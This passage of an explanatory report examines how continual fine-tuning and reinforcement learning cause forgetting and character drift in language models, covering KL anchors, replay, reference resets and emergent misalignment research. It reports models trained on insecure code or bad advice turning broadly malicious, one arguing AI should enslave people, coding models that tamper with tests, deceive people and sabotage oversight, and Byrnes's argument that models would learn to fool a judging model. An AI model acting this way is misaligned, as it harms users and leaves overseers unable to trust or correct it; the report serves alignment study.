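| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

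Chen, Razin and colleagues used a KL penalty with β = 0.05 in their standard runs. Removing it had little effect on how much the models learned or forgot, except when Llama models learned instruction following. Models trained with a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm learned less than those trained with GRPO, but also forgot little. The team concludes that most of the protection against forgetting came from on-policy data.

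The difference was especially large in ordinary conversation. Before training, Llama 8B's replies beat GPT-4's in 41.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark. Its win rate was zero after supervised training on the Countdown puzzle and 42.0% after reinforcement learning on it.

Generating fresh answers at every step would take a lot of compute, so the researchers tested generating them less often. Training on correct answers that the starting model had written beforehand still caused severe forgetting. When they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, the model matched or beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the new task, with mild forgetting or none.

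*RL's Razor* alone can't easily explain why training on the starting model's own correct answers failed to keep models close to it. Those answers are samples from π₀⁺, the nearest perfect model, so an ideal learner trained on enough of them would reach π₀⁺. But Chen, Razin and colleagues sampled only five answers per prompt, and their small models ended up far from the start. A one-billion-parameter Llama model had a measured KL of 39.3 after learning MMLU from its own earlier answers, compared with 4.1 after reinforcement learning. The model probably overfitted those few answers, which fresh samples would help prevent.

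KL also predicted forgetting less well in these experiments, with a correlation of 0.52. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned MMLU, it lost 14.0 points with a KL of 3.0 after training on its own answers, but 11.9 points with a KL of 9.2 after training on the larger model's answers. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of drift and found that two models with nearly identical drift retained 83% and 95% of their earlier performance. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026), the model trained with reinforcement learning kept more old skills despite a larger KL. This is weaker evidence against the claim about new-task KL, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the old tasks and started reinforcement learning from the supervised fine-tuned model.

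### Supervised fine-tuning with gentler settings

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that on-policy data is the key to avoiding forgetting. They argue, as Liu and colleagues did for adapters, that much of the forgetting came from settings chosen to maximise the new skill. When they retrained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on tool use with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, it scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on the old skills.

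They also repeated the worst case in the table, Llama 8B on MMLU. With gentler settings, supervised fine-tuning matched the gain from reinforcement learning with essentially no loss elsewhere. When Chen, Razin and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate in one of their supervised runs, the model failed to learn the task fully. Smaller batches may explain the difference, since they allow more small steps in the same number of passes over the data.

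This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to cause severe forgetting. It is weaker evidence against *RL's Razor*, which already compared many settings, although its lowest learning rate may not have been low enough. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that on-policy training has a practical advantage, because it tolerated a wider range of settings than supervised fine-tuning. The on-policy method they mainly tested was self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that can see the example answer guides the model through its own attempts. It too could cause a lot of forgetting for a small extra gain. The wider range matters because a developer can tune for retention only by testing the things worth retaining, and nobody has a complete list of what a model learned in pretraining.

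On-policy training doesn't guarantee that a model stays close to its starting point either. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a better balance of learning and forgetting than GRPO, but *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives that self-distillation causes extra forgetting whenever the copy of the model that guides training favours different correct answers from the starting model. The derivation assumes that forgetting follows KL, so the doubts about that relationship apply here too.

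### Does reinforcement learning exceed the base model's reach?

If reinforcement learning only reweights what a model already produces, it should have trouble teaching the model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

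pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time counts for 0.01 in pass@1 and 0.92 in pass@256. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, and pass@256 comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all. If a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training makes it always solve the first and never the second, pass@1 rises from 5% to 50% while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

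Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. To check whether lucky guesses could explain the result, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved in a school mathematics test. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution had sound reasoning.

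They also found that the base model had low perplexity on answers from a trained model, which means it already assigned those answers high probability. This check covered only two problems, but it is direct evidence that the trained model was still reasoning in ways inherited from the base model. Supervised training on answers from a stronger model did raise pass@k throughout. The property that makes such training riskier for old behaviour may therefore also let it teach more. In their test, a small KL penalty did not prevent the narrowing, and coverage at 128 attempts was much lower with the penalty than without it.

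In reply, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling average can hide new abilities. Training usually samples about eight answers per problem. Even one correct answer suggests a success rate of roughly one in eight, which already puts pass@256 at almost 100%, so further training on that problem can't raise it. It can only make the model favour some solutions over others, and the model may then lose rare solutions to other problems.

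After a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on mathematics, it could solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it could no longer solve an even larger number that the base model had solved. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training only on problems for which none of the model's eight sampled answers was correct raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests.

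The base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solvable problems. A model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of failing it 256 times in a row. Chen, Zheng and colleagues analyze this sampling noise. Their best method also roughly matched the base model's pass@256 on three of four tests, where the improvement was 0.4 points or less. On the fourth, a competition with 30 problems, the improvement was 10 points, or three problems. When none of the samples for a problem is correct, that method can only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which shifts probability to the model's other possible outputs.

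So the reply suggests that reinforcement learning can reach some new solutions, but it confirms that standard training narrows what the model can do. This narrowing is a loss of the pretrained prior. *RL's Razor* could easily have missed it, because a model can keep its average score on old tests while losing unusual approaches it only occasionally needed.

### From single runs to learning after release

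These experiments are all much shorter than the time a deployed model would spend learning continually. Chen, Razin and colleagues trained for two passes through 10,000 to 13,000 prompts, and each run in *RL's Razor* started from the same original checkpoint. Neither study tested prolonged training with reference resets. The closest evidence on a sequence of tasks comes from robotics. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train large pretrained robot models on one task after another and found little forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning in place of reinforcement learning caused a lot of forgetting.

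A preference for the nearest solution helps less when that solution is far away. In a simulation by Chen, Razin and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting as they moved the new behaviour further from anything the model already did. A language model that never succeeds at a very hard task has no success to reinforce, but *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training on a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond its base model's limits. Suppose six stages each begin with a 10% success rate. Each stage needs to move the model only 2.3 nats, but together they could move it 13.8, because each stage favours models near its own starting point rather than near the original model.

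The theorem also concerns the nearest way to obtain reward, which may not involve doing the job. Suppose a coding model initially passes a set of tests honestly in one attempt out of 1,000 and by tampering with the tests in one out of 100. Of the models that always pass, the one nearest to this starting model cheats 91% of the time.

A deployed system may not learn on-policy. Its logs come from whichever version was running, and they may also include users' corrections and other agents' work. Cursor's five-hour cycle could keep the data fresh enough, since Chen, Razin and colleagues needed new answers only once per pass. Training on several months of stored records would be closer to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Developers have a reason to use such records because, according to *TSRL* (2026), reinforcement learning typically needs substantially more interaction data. Shenfeld and colleagues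 did not study reinforcement learning from older data.

Developers could combine stored records with a little on-policy data. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a series of tasks while replaying the model's own outputs. This reduced the average loss on earlier tasks from 13.9 points to 2.3 with a replay budget of 1%, and to 0.7 with a budget of 10%. This kind of replay is a form of anchor, but it takes much less compute than replaying a large part of the pretraining data.

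Most of these studies measured drift with tests of skill. Chen, Razin and colleagues also used two safety tests, which check how a model responds to harmful requests and to attempts to talk it out of refusing. A model could pass both and still have become colder or less honest in conversations that neither test covers.

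## Do anchors preserve character as well as skills?

The clearest evidence that character can change while skills survive is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. Afterwards the model gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave people.

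### How a narrow lesson spreads

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, which makes reading the training data a less reliable way to catch harmful examples.

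Reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment. The same team, at OpenAI, trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a full example answer. The researchers think this suggests that general malice is easy to learn, perhaps because the model already represents it. A version of o3-mini without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the ordinary version, whereas safety training made no such difference in supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more when a model trains on its own outputs, which fits the evidence that on-policy training mostly strengthens what a model already does.

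Few developers would reward wrong answers on purpose, but a coding agent can earn reward by cheating on tests. The OpenAI team studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding problems and found no misalignment on its main evaluation for broad misalignment, but the models deceived people more and sabotaged oversight more often.

Limiting the number of trainable weights doesn't prevent emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues produced it with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers, about 0.05% as many as the matrix itself. Models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers remained coherent.

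### Malicious characters in the pretrained prior

The OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder to find out what changes inside these models. The autoencoder breaks a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. The team trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, then looked for features that became more active after training on wrong answers. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

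The most powerful was the "toxic persona" feature, which in pretraining-style text responds most strongly to the speech of morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o talk like a comic-book villain, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. The researchers' explanation is that a villain or a sarcastic adviser is a plausible source of bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens those characters in the model, and it takes on the rest of their behaviour as well.

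Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Training on subtly harmful advice made 17% to 35% of their answers misaligned, depending on the model and subject. In Gemma 3 27B, amplifying one feature linked to requests for an "evil" assistant made 62% of answers misaligned without any harmful training. Only about a fifth of the features the researchers picked for their suspicious descriptions caused misalignment. Some of the features that harmful training suppressed could restore good behaviour when amplified. Amplifying one for polite expressions of uncertainty cut Gemma 2's misalignment after training on harmful medical advice from 27.5% to 1.25%.

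They then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features. The top results included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination and a lot of cynical political blogging. The models' real pretraining data is private, so the search shows what kind of text activates the features but doesn't prove that such text created them.

A model that stays close to its pretrained prior can therefore have a terrible character. A short calculation shows how close. Suppose a malicious character writes a share w of the reference model's replies. The reference then gives every possible reply at least w times the probability that the malicious character gives it, so

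KL(malicious character‖reference) ≤ −ln w

If the reference model plays a malicious character one time in a thousand, a model that always plays that character has a KL divergence from the reference of at most 6.9 nats over a whole reply of any length. The model doesn't need to learn how the character talks, because the reference can already play it.

The evidence so far is fairly reassuring about replaying raw web text, even though it includes many descriptions of villains. When Vetter and colleagues took the documents that most activated a harmful feature, tidied them into answers and fine-tuned models on them, misalignment never exceeded 4.6%, and the highest rates came with much incoherence. Question-and-answer pairs written by a language model on the same themes raised misalignment to 10.4% in Gemma 3, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs based on random documents gave 4.0%. One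 interpretation they offer is that harmful fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant role, and that a story about a villain does not do this because the villain isn't the assistant. But many of the models trained on human text were too incoherent to be a good test, and the OpenAI team saw some misaligned answers after training GPT-4o briefly on harmless human-written data.

### Testing anchors against emergent misalignment

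*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of anchors. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 chat models on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, with 5,400 examples of each. Then they asked the models 24 open-ended questions on other subjects, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for alignment and coherence. They also tested whether the models still gave harmful answers in the subject they had trained on. A good defence would preserve that behaviour, because here it stands in for whatever a developer wants to teach.

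One defence was a KL penalty that kept the model close to the original chat model on the training examples. Another penalised changes in the activations. A third mixed in harmless conversations equal to 5% of the training data, with answers from a public dataset or the original model. This is a form of replay, although it replays the kind of text used in post-training. A more selective version used only conversations that misaligned models predicted much worse than an aligned model did, and excluded refusals. The table averages the results for the 7-billion-parameter model over the four subjects.

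| Training | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, trained subject | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Harmful data, no defence | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Penalty on activation changes | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Random conversations | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Conversations with the model's own answers | 2.4% | 37.2% | 12.9% |
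| Selected conversations | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The KL penalty and all three kinds of replay removed most of the emergent misalignment. The KL penalty also kept answers the most coherent, but it roughly halved the intended behaviour. That is unsurprising, because Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the same examples that taught the new behaviour, and a model can't learn to give bad medical answers without departing from the original model on medical questions.

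Changing the strength of the penalty did not always help. With medical advice, the results were as follows:

| KL coefficient | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% |

No penalty setting stopped misalignment from spreading beyond medicine while leaving the medical behaviour intact. With insecure code, however, a penalty coefficient of 0.03 cut general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and left the coding behaviour almost unchanged. A developer who tuned the penalty on code could therefore choose a value that is much too weak for medicine.

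Scale also changed the ranking. In the 32-billion-parameter model, general misalignment averaged 30.3% without a defence, 2.8% with the KL penalty and 4.5% with selected conversations. Raising the amount of selected data from 5% to 50% reduced misalignment to 0.3% but took much more compute. The selection method also requires misaligned models for comparison, so a developer must already know what kind of bad character to guard against. It still worked on insecure code when the comparison models had been trained only on bad medical, legal and security advice, which suggests that it generalises to some extent.

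The penalty on activation changes failed at every strength from 0.01 to 1, though those strengths may have been too low. It acts on the network's internal state, so it should have been well suited to protecting character. Most of the scores come from single runs, and two listings of what looks like the same legal experiment give 2.2% and 3.0%, so small differences between methods mean little.

The KL penalty affected harmless tasks unevenly. One task used an arithmetic in which the usual symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning brought accuracy to between 30% and 38%, but the model with the penalty learned nothing. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the penalty slightly improved the score, from 41.6% to 44.6%. The penalty seems to have kept the model from learning things that contradicted what it already knew well,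 but not from learning something unfamiliar.

### Confining a behaviour to one subject

A KL penalty can let a model learn bad medical advice and leave its wider character alone if the penalty applies to other subjects. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Without a penalty, it gave misaligned answers to about 60% of medical questions and 40% of general ones. They then generated matching questions and answers in other subjects, such as finance, and minimised

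loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL from the original model on the other subjects

This is replay with a KL term. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. Those questions did not ask for financial or similar advice, so the protection extended somewhat beyond the text that the penalty covered.

A model that gave no misaligned answers did not always have a safe character. Some models trained with a weaker penalty also gave none, but misaligned answers appeared when the researchers scaled up the weight changes from fine-tuning. Training had moved the weights towards general malice, but not far enough to affect the answers. With a stronger penalty, scaling up the changes produced no misaligned answers. When the researchers removed the penalty from a successfully confined model and kept training it on the medical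 data, it became generally misaligned, so the anchor had to stay in place for as long as the harmful training continued.

Their measurements help explain why the narrow behaviour is unstable. Being malicious in general is an easier rule for this network than being malicious only about medicine. The generally misaligned models fitted the medical data better, needed smaller weight changes to do so, and lost less accuracy when the researchers added noise to those changes.

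It seems odd that general malice should fit medical data better than medical malice does. One of the researchers offered a possible reason in a discussion of the results. A narrow rule needs an internal check for whether a question is medical, and the loss punishes any failure of that check severely. Suppose the narrow model usually gives the bad answer in the data a probability of 0.6, but its check fails 5% of the time and the probability then falls to 0.001. Its average loss is

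0.95 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 6.91 ≈ 0.83

A generally malicious model that always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.69. A reader objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, so a check for whether a question is medical should rarely fail. The researcher presented the idea as a hypothesis, and the results so far don't show whether it is correct.

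The evidence on replay without a KL term conflicts. When Turner and colleagues mixed bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects, the model became generally misaligned even though five-sixths of the data was good. When they diluted the bad advice enough to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, harmless conversations equal to 5% of the data removed most of the misalignment. The two studies used different models, training setups and harmless data. General conversation may define the Assistant's character more clearly than advice about finance does. Using replay to protect character requires knowing which text protects it, and no study has yet settled this.

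Misalignment can be repaired with little further training. The OpenAI team took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, but that model was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. This suggests that the model still had its good character and had only stopped expressing it. But the researchers knew exactly what had gone wrong, and they caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

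### What survives ordinary post-training

All these experiments anchor a model to its post-trained version, so they protect the Assistant persona. They don't show how much of the pretrained prior remains in the model. Marks and colleagues collected some evidence on this to support their theory that post-training selects a character from pretraining.

They find that assistants still behave much like base models outside the chat format. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a plain request for a poem about cats, without conversation markers, it treated the request as a line in a programming notebook and continued with the notebook's metadata. This suggests that the ability to continue human documents survives post-training, and it counts against the idea that a hidden agent pursues its own aims in every format. However, this is an impression from use, with no measured rate, and users of a chat product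 rarely see this situation.

The coin-flip experiment showed a subtler change. Anthropic's researchers wrote a user's message that promised one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would calculate the odds of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin came up heads, or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it came up tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants with different tasks, including versions that swapped heads and tails, it consistently favoured the task it had preferred in earlier tests. The base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

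A coin flip isn't biased towards dice problems, so post-training made the model a worse predictor here. The Assistant's preferences had affected text the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues consider several explanations. The network might have acquired preferences of its own, or it might now predict that events in general will go the way the Assistant would like. The Assistant's traits might also have spread to every character the model writes. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, which have very different implications for what is left of the prior.

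Evidence from inside the networks suggests that post-training preserves much of the base model. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on its post-trained version, so many features keep roughly the same meaning. Lu and colleagues found a direction in activation space that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction already existed in base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. In one setting, Minder and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model.

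The new features are few, but they tend to concern refusals, responses to false information and questions about the model's emotions, which are central to an assistant's character. A change to 1% of the features could therefore matter more than a change to many features for, say, place names. Marks and colleagues also warn that inherited features may be easier for current tools to interpret, in which case researchers would systematically underestimate what is new. Transfer is also imperfect among the features that researchers can identify.

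### Measuring attachment to the prior

If developers want to know whether years of updates are wearing away the pretrained prior, they need something to measure. Output KL is the most obvious choice, and it does register emergent misalignment. In Turner and colleagues' experiment, the generally misaligned models had about twice as much KL from the original chat model as the narrowly misaligned ones, even on medical questions. But that comparison required a second model that had learned the same lesson more narrowly. Without one, it is hard to say how much KL is too much. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, general misalignment rose from about 0.08% to 18.8%. If nothing else about the answers had changed, the cost would have been

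0.188 × ln(0.188/0.0008) + 0.812 × ln(0.812/0.9992) ≈ 0.86 nats

for a whole answer. A harmless new habit, such as opening with a summary, could easily cost more.

Completions outside chat test more directly what a model has kept from pretraining, because they can be compared with the base model's. The coin-flip test is a good example, since it has a known right answer and a control. Ordinary document completions are a poor guide to character, though, because a model could continue notebooks and novels perfectly and still be cruel to the people who talk to it. Becoming more like a base model can even be a fault. After Vetter and colleagues trained chat models on raw web documents, the models often produced text that resembled web pages instead of answering the question.

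Looking at internal features can reveal a change of character before it affects behaviour. In the OpenAI experiments, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat on coding problems but had passed the main test. Counting how many features a model shares with its base would give a misleadingly good result, because the toxic persona is inherited from pretraining, so a developer has to check which inherited features are active. The size of a change is also an unreliable guide, as Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a feature's activity had risen and how much misalignment it could cause. Their method looks only for changes in existing features, so it could miss a new source of bad behaviour.

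Readable reasoning is another kind of evidence, which people can check without special tools. Before the harmful training, o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT while working out an answer. Afterwards it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona" or as "AntiGPT". Its reasoning was still readable, so people could see that its character had changed. These descriptions appeared only some of the time, so their absence would not have proved that the model was safe. If later training made the reasoning unreadable, that would suggest a departure from human language, but it would be little evidence of whether the Assistant had become more or less kind.

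## Would anchors hold over many rounds of learning?

Most experiments on anchors cover one round of training or a short series. At Cursor's fastest pace of a release every five hours, a model could go through about 1,750 versions in a year. The developer would have to choose an earlier version as the reference for each one, and the effects of those choices can accumulate.

### A fixed reference or a moving one

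A KL penalty with a fixed reference always compares the model with the original, so it penalizes everything the model has learned since, including what the developer wanted it to learn. In the earlier case, six stages of training each begin with a 10% success rate, so the original model would succeed at the final task once in a million attempts. If success earns a reward of 1, β is 0.1 and the original model is the reference throughout, the best model under the penalty succeeds at the final task only 2.2% of the time. If the developer instead makes a new reference at the start of each stage, the best model succeeds more than 99.9% of the time at every stage.

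This is the attraction of a reference reset, which replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. But after a reset, the penalty no longer takes account of how far the model had already moved. A round that reaches the optimum under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. With a reset, the next round does the same to the result. After n rounds on the same reward,

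πₙ(x) = π₀(x) e^(n r(x)/β) / Zₙ

where Zₙ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is also the optimum for a single round with a coefficient of β/n, so ten rounds at β = 1 with resets are equivalent to one round at β = 0.1. The table follows a behaviour that starts at 1% and has a reward advantage of 1 over everything else.

| Round | Share of answers | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
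|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.056 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.12 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 92% | 0.050 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.003 | 4.6 |

With a fixed reference, the behaviour would have stayed at 2.7% however many rounds the developer ran.

A developer who compared each release only with the one before it could easily miss this, as the third column shows. No round moves the model more than about 0.12 nats from its reference, and all ten steps add up to only 0.49 nats, yet the final model is 4.6 nats from the original. Unlike a distance, the KL divergence between the first and last models can be larger than the sum of the steps between them. Reverse KL is large when a rare behaviour becomes common in one step, but each small step starts from a reference in which the behaviour is already a little less rare.

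In real training, however, rounds stop short of their optimum and the rewards change. When the rewards differ, their effects add up in the exponent, so a habit that gains 0.1 in half the rounds and loses 0.1 in the other half ends up where it started. If it gains 0.1 in every round, 100 rounds boost it as much as ten rounds boosted the behaviour in the table. Resets are therefore riskiest for habits that almost every task rewards a little, such as telling users what they want to hear.

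A developer could penalise the model both for departing from a recent copy, with coefficient β₁, and for departing from the original, with coefficient β₂. If the reward stays the same, the odds of a behaviour eventually settle at e^(Δ/β₂) times their original value, where Δ is the behaviour's reward advantage. β₁ affects only how many rounds this takes, so only the penalty for departing from the original limits long-run change, including useful learning. With β₂ at 0.1, the behaviour in the table still approaches 99.6%, and with β₂ at 1 it never exceeds 2.7%.

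The original model may also be the wrong thing to preserve. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey that the target of alignment moves as regulations and cultural norms change and developers discover new faults. They describe continual alignment as training on current preferences with an added term that anchors the model to its previously aligned versions. A fixed reference would limit corrections as well as harmful drift.

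### NVIDIA's prolonged training

Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used resets in a long reinforcement learning project, described in *Scaling Up RL*. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason step by step. They trained it on 136,000 automatically checked problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU hours.

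The team kept a KL penalty mainly to stop the model's answers from becoming too similar. They used GRPO, which learns by comparing several answers to the same problem, usually 16 in their training. If all 16 are alike and earn the same score, the model learns nothing from the comparison. In a test without the penalty or any other remedy, the model's outputs became much less random early in training and stayed that way. A small penalty reduced this problem, as did a change to the algorithm that let unlikely tokens gain probability faster, and the team used both.

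Other developers had recently argued that a model naturally moves far from its starting point as it learns to reason at length, so the KL penalty should be removed. Liu, Diao and colleagues reply that this often applies to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, but their starting model could already reason coherently. They also wanted to keep the model from drifting too far from a stable reference and from overfitting to misleading rewards.

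As training went on, however, the KL term increasingly dominated the objective and the updates shrank. When the team extended the first run without changes, scores on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell suddenly. At other times progress stalled while the KL divergence spiked. In response, the team replaced the reference with a more recent copy of the model and cleared the optimiser's running averages. Training recovered, and scores kept rising in later runs.

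The final model improved on the original by 13.9% in coding, 54.8% on logic puzzles, 25.1% in science and 18.1% in instruction following. The gain in mathematics was 14.7% according to the abstract and 15.7% according to the results section. Part of the improvement on puzzles came from better formatting. The original model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets, so it failed even easy arithmetic.

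The project shows that a small model can keep improving through repeated resets, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the resets. Each one changed both the reference and the optimiser, and the team often added data, adjusted the rewards or sampled more answers at the same time. A stale optimiser could have caused some of the trouble.

It is also weak evidence about preserving the pretrained prior, which wasn't the team's aim. The penalty coefficient was 0.0001, which is 500 times smaller than the 0.05 in the open-source library mentioned earlier. With a coefficient that small, the formula for the optimum allows a one-in-a-million behaviour to grow to about half of all answers for a reward advantage of about 0.0014. This is only a rough guide because GRPO rescales rewards, but such a weak penalty would do little to preserve the prior even without resets. In the third run, the model started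 repeating its answers and failing to stop, which people rarely do when they write. The team fixed this by penalising answers that didn't end properly. Its evaluations covered the five trained subjects but did not test the model's character or how well it predicted ordinary human text.

### Byrnes's argument about open-ended learning

NVIDIA's model learned to solve problems whose answers people already knew. Steven Byrnes, who mostly researches the risks of brain-like AI, considers a far more demanding kind of learning. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) argues that a superintelligent AI would by default lie, cheat and steal whenever this served its goals, and would not care who got hurt.

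He first asks how an AI could do something as difficult as inventing a new field of science. Random actions would almost never succeed, and he thinks there are only two practical ways to find the right ones. The first is imitation, where the AI learns to do what skilled people do. The second is what he calls consequentialism, where the AI wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about. In his view, today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, and they aren't ruthless because the people they imitate mostly aren't. A search for whatever achieves an objective has no such restraint, so an objective like "it's bad to lie" effectively becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

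Byrnes then imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Nobody gave humans in 30,000 BC training data, yet they and their descendants invented language, science and industry. He asks what the models would need to make comparable progress.

He argues that notes in the context window wouldn't be enough, because models struggle with large bodies of interrelated ideas that are unlike anything in their weights. He compares this to asking a series of capable adults to invent linear algebra when each has an hour and can only leave notes for the next. Even with excellent notes, nobody would have time to learn the ideas well enough to add to them. So the models would have to update their weights, and over time they would train almost entirely on material they had produced themselves.

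The system would then need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. If the models kept whatever seemed right, Byrnes expects their errors would compound until the whole system broke down. The choice therefore has to depend on whether the ideas work, which gives the system an objective. He writes that with enough learning from that objective, "all the niceness of pretraining gets diluted away".

Byrnes believes that language models can't do this kind of learning at all. He expects superintelligence to come from some other design and to be ruthless by default for the same reason. But he also claims that if a language model did become capable of open-ended learning, it would lose what it inherited from humans in the process, and this is the part of his argument that matters for anchors.

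### Can character training keep up?

One commenter agreed with Byrnes that open-ended learning would probably require weight updates, but doubted that the objective would end up being entirely about outcomes. The commenter suggested that developers could continue character training alongside everything else, so that it always made up a meaningful share of what the model learned. Lambert defines character training as post-training that aims to build traits, values and manner into the weights. It uses the same algorithms as other post-training, and he describes it as largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026.

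The commenter also thought that a model's existing values could guide what it learns. People interpret new experiences in light of what they already care about, and this often strengthens their values. Someone pursuing a difficult subgoal usually notices if success is taking them away from what they originally wanted. A model could similarly check its updates against its current character, which would start out decent. The commenter gave these measures an over 50% chance of keeping the model's character intact, but was less confident about superintelligence.

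Byrnes's main reply is that character training depends on what the model learned in pretraining. A developer might put "I will be honest" before a model's response, expecting honest text to follow. Byrnes argues that this works only because people who write such things in the pretraining data usually go on to be honest. If those people had always lied instead, the same statement would train the model to lie. So the further the weights move from their pretrained state, the less reason there is to expect character training to work.

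A developer could instead use a frozen copy of an earlier model to judge the current one, but Byrnes thinks this also fails. He thinks the model will find ways to fool the judge if training pushes hard for the judge's approval. If training can change the model only slightly, as under a conventional KL penalty, he expects the model to drift until such small corrections can no longer bring it back.

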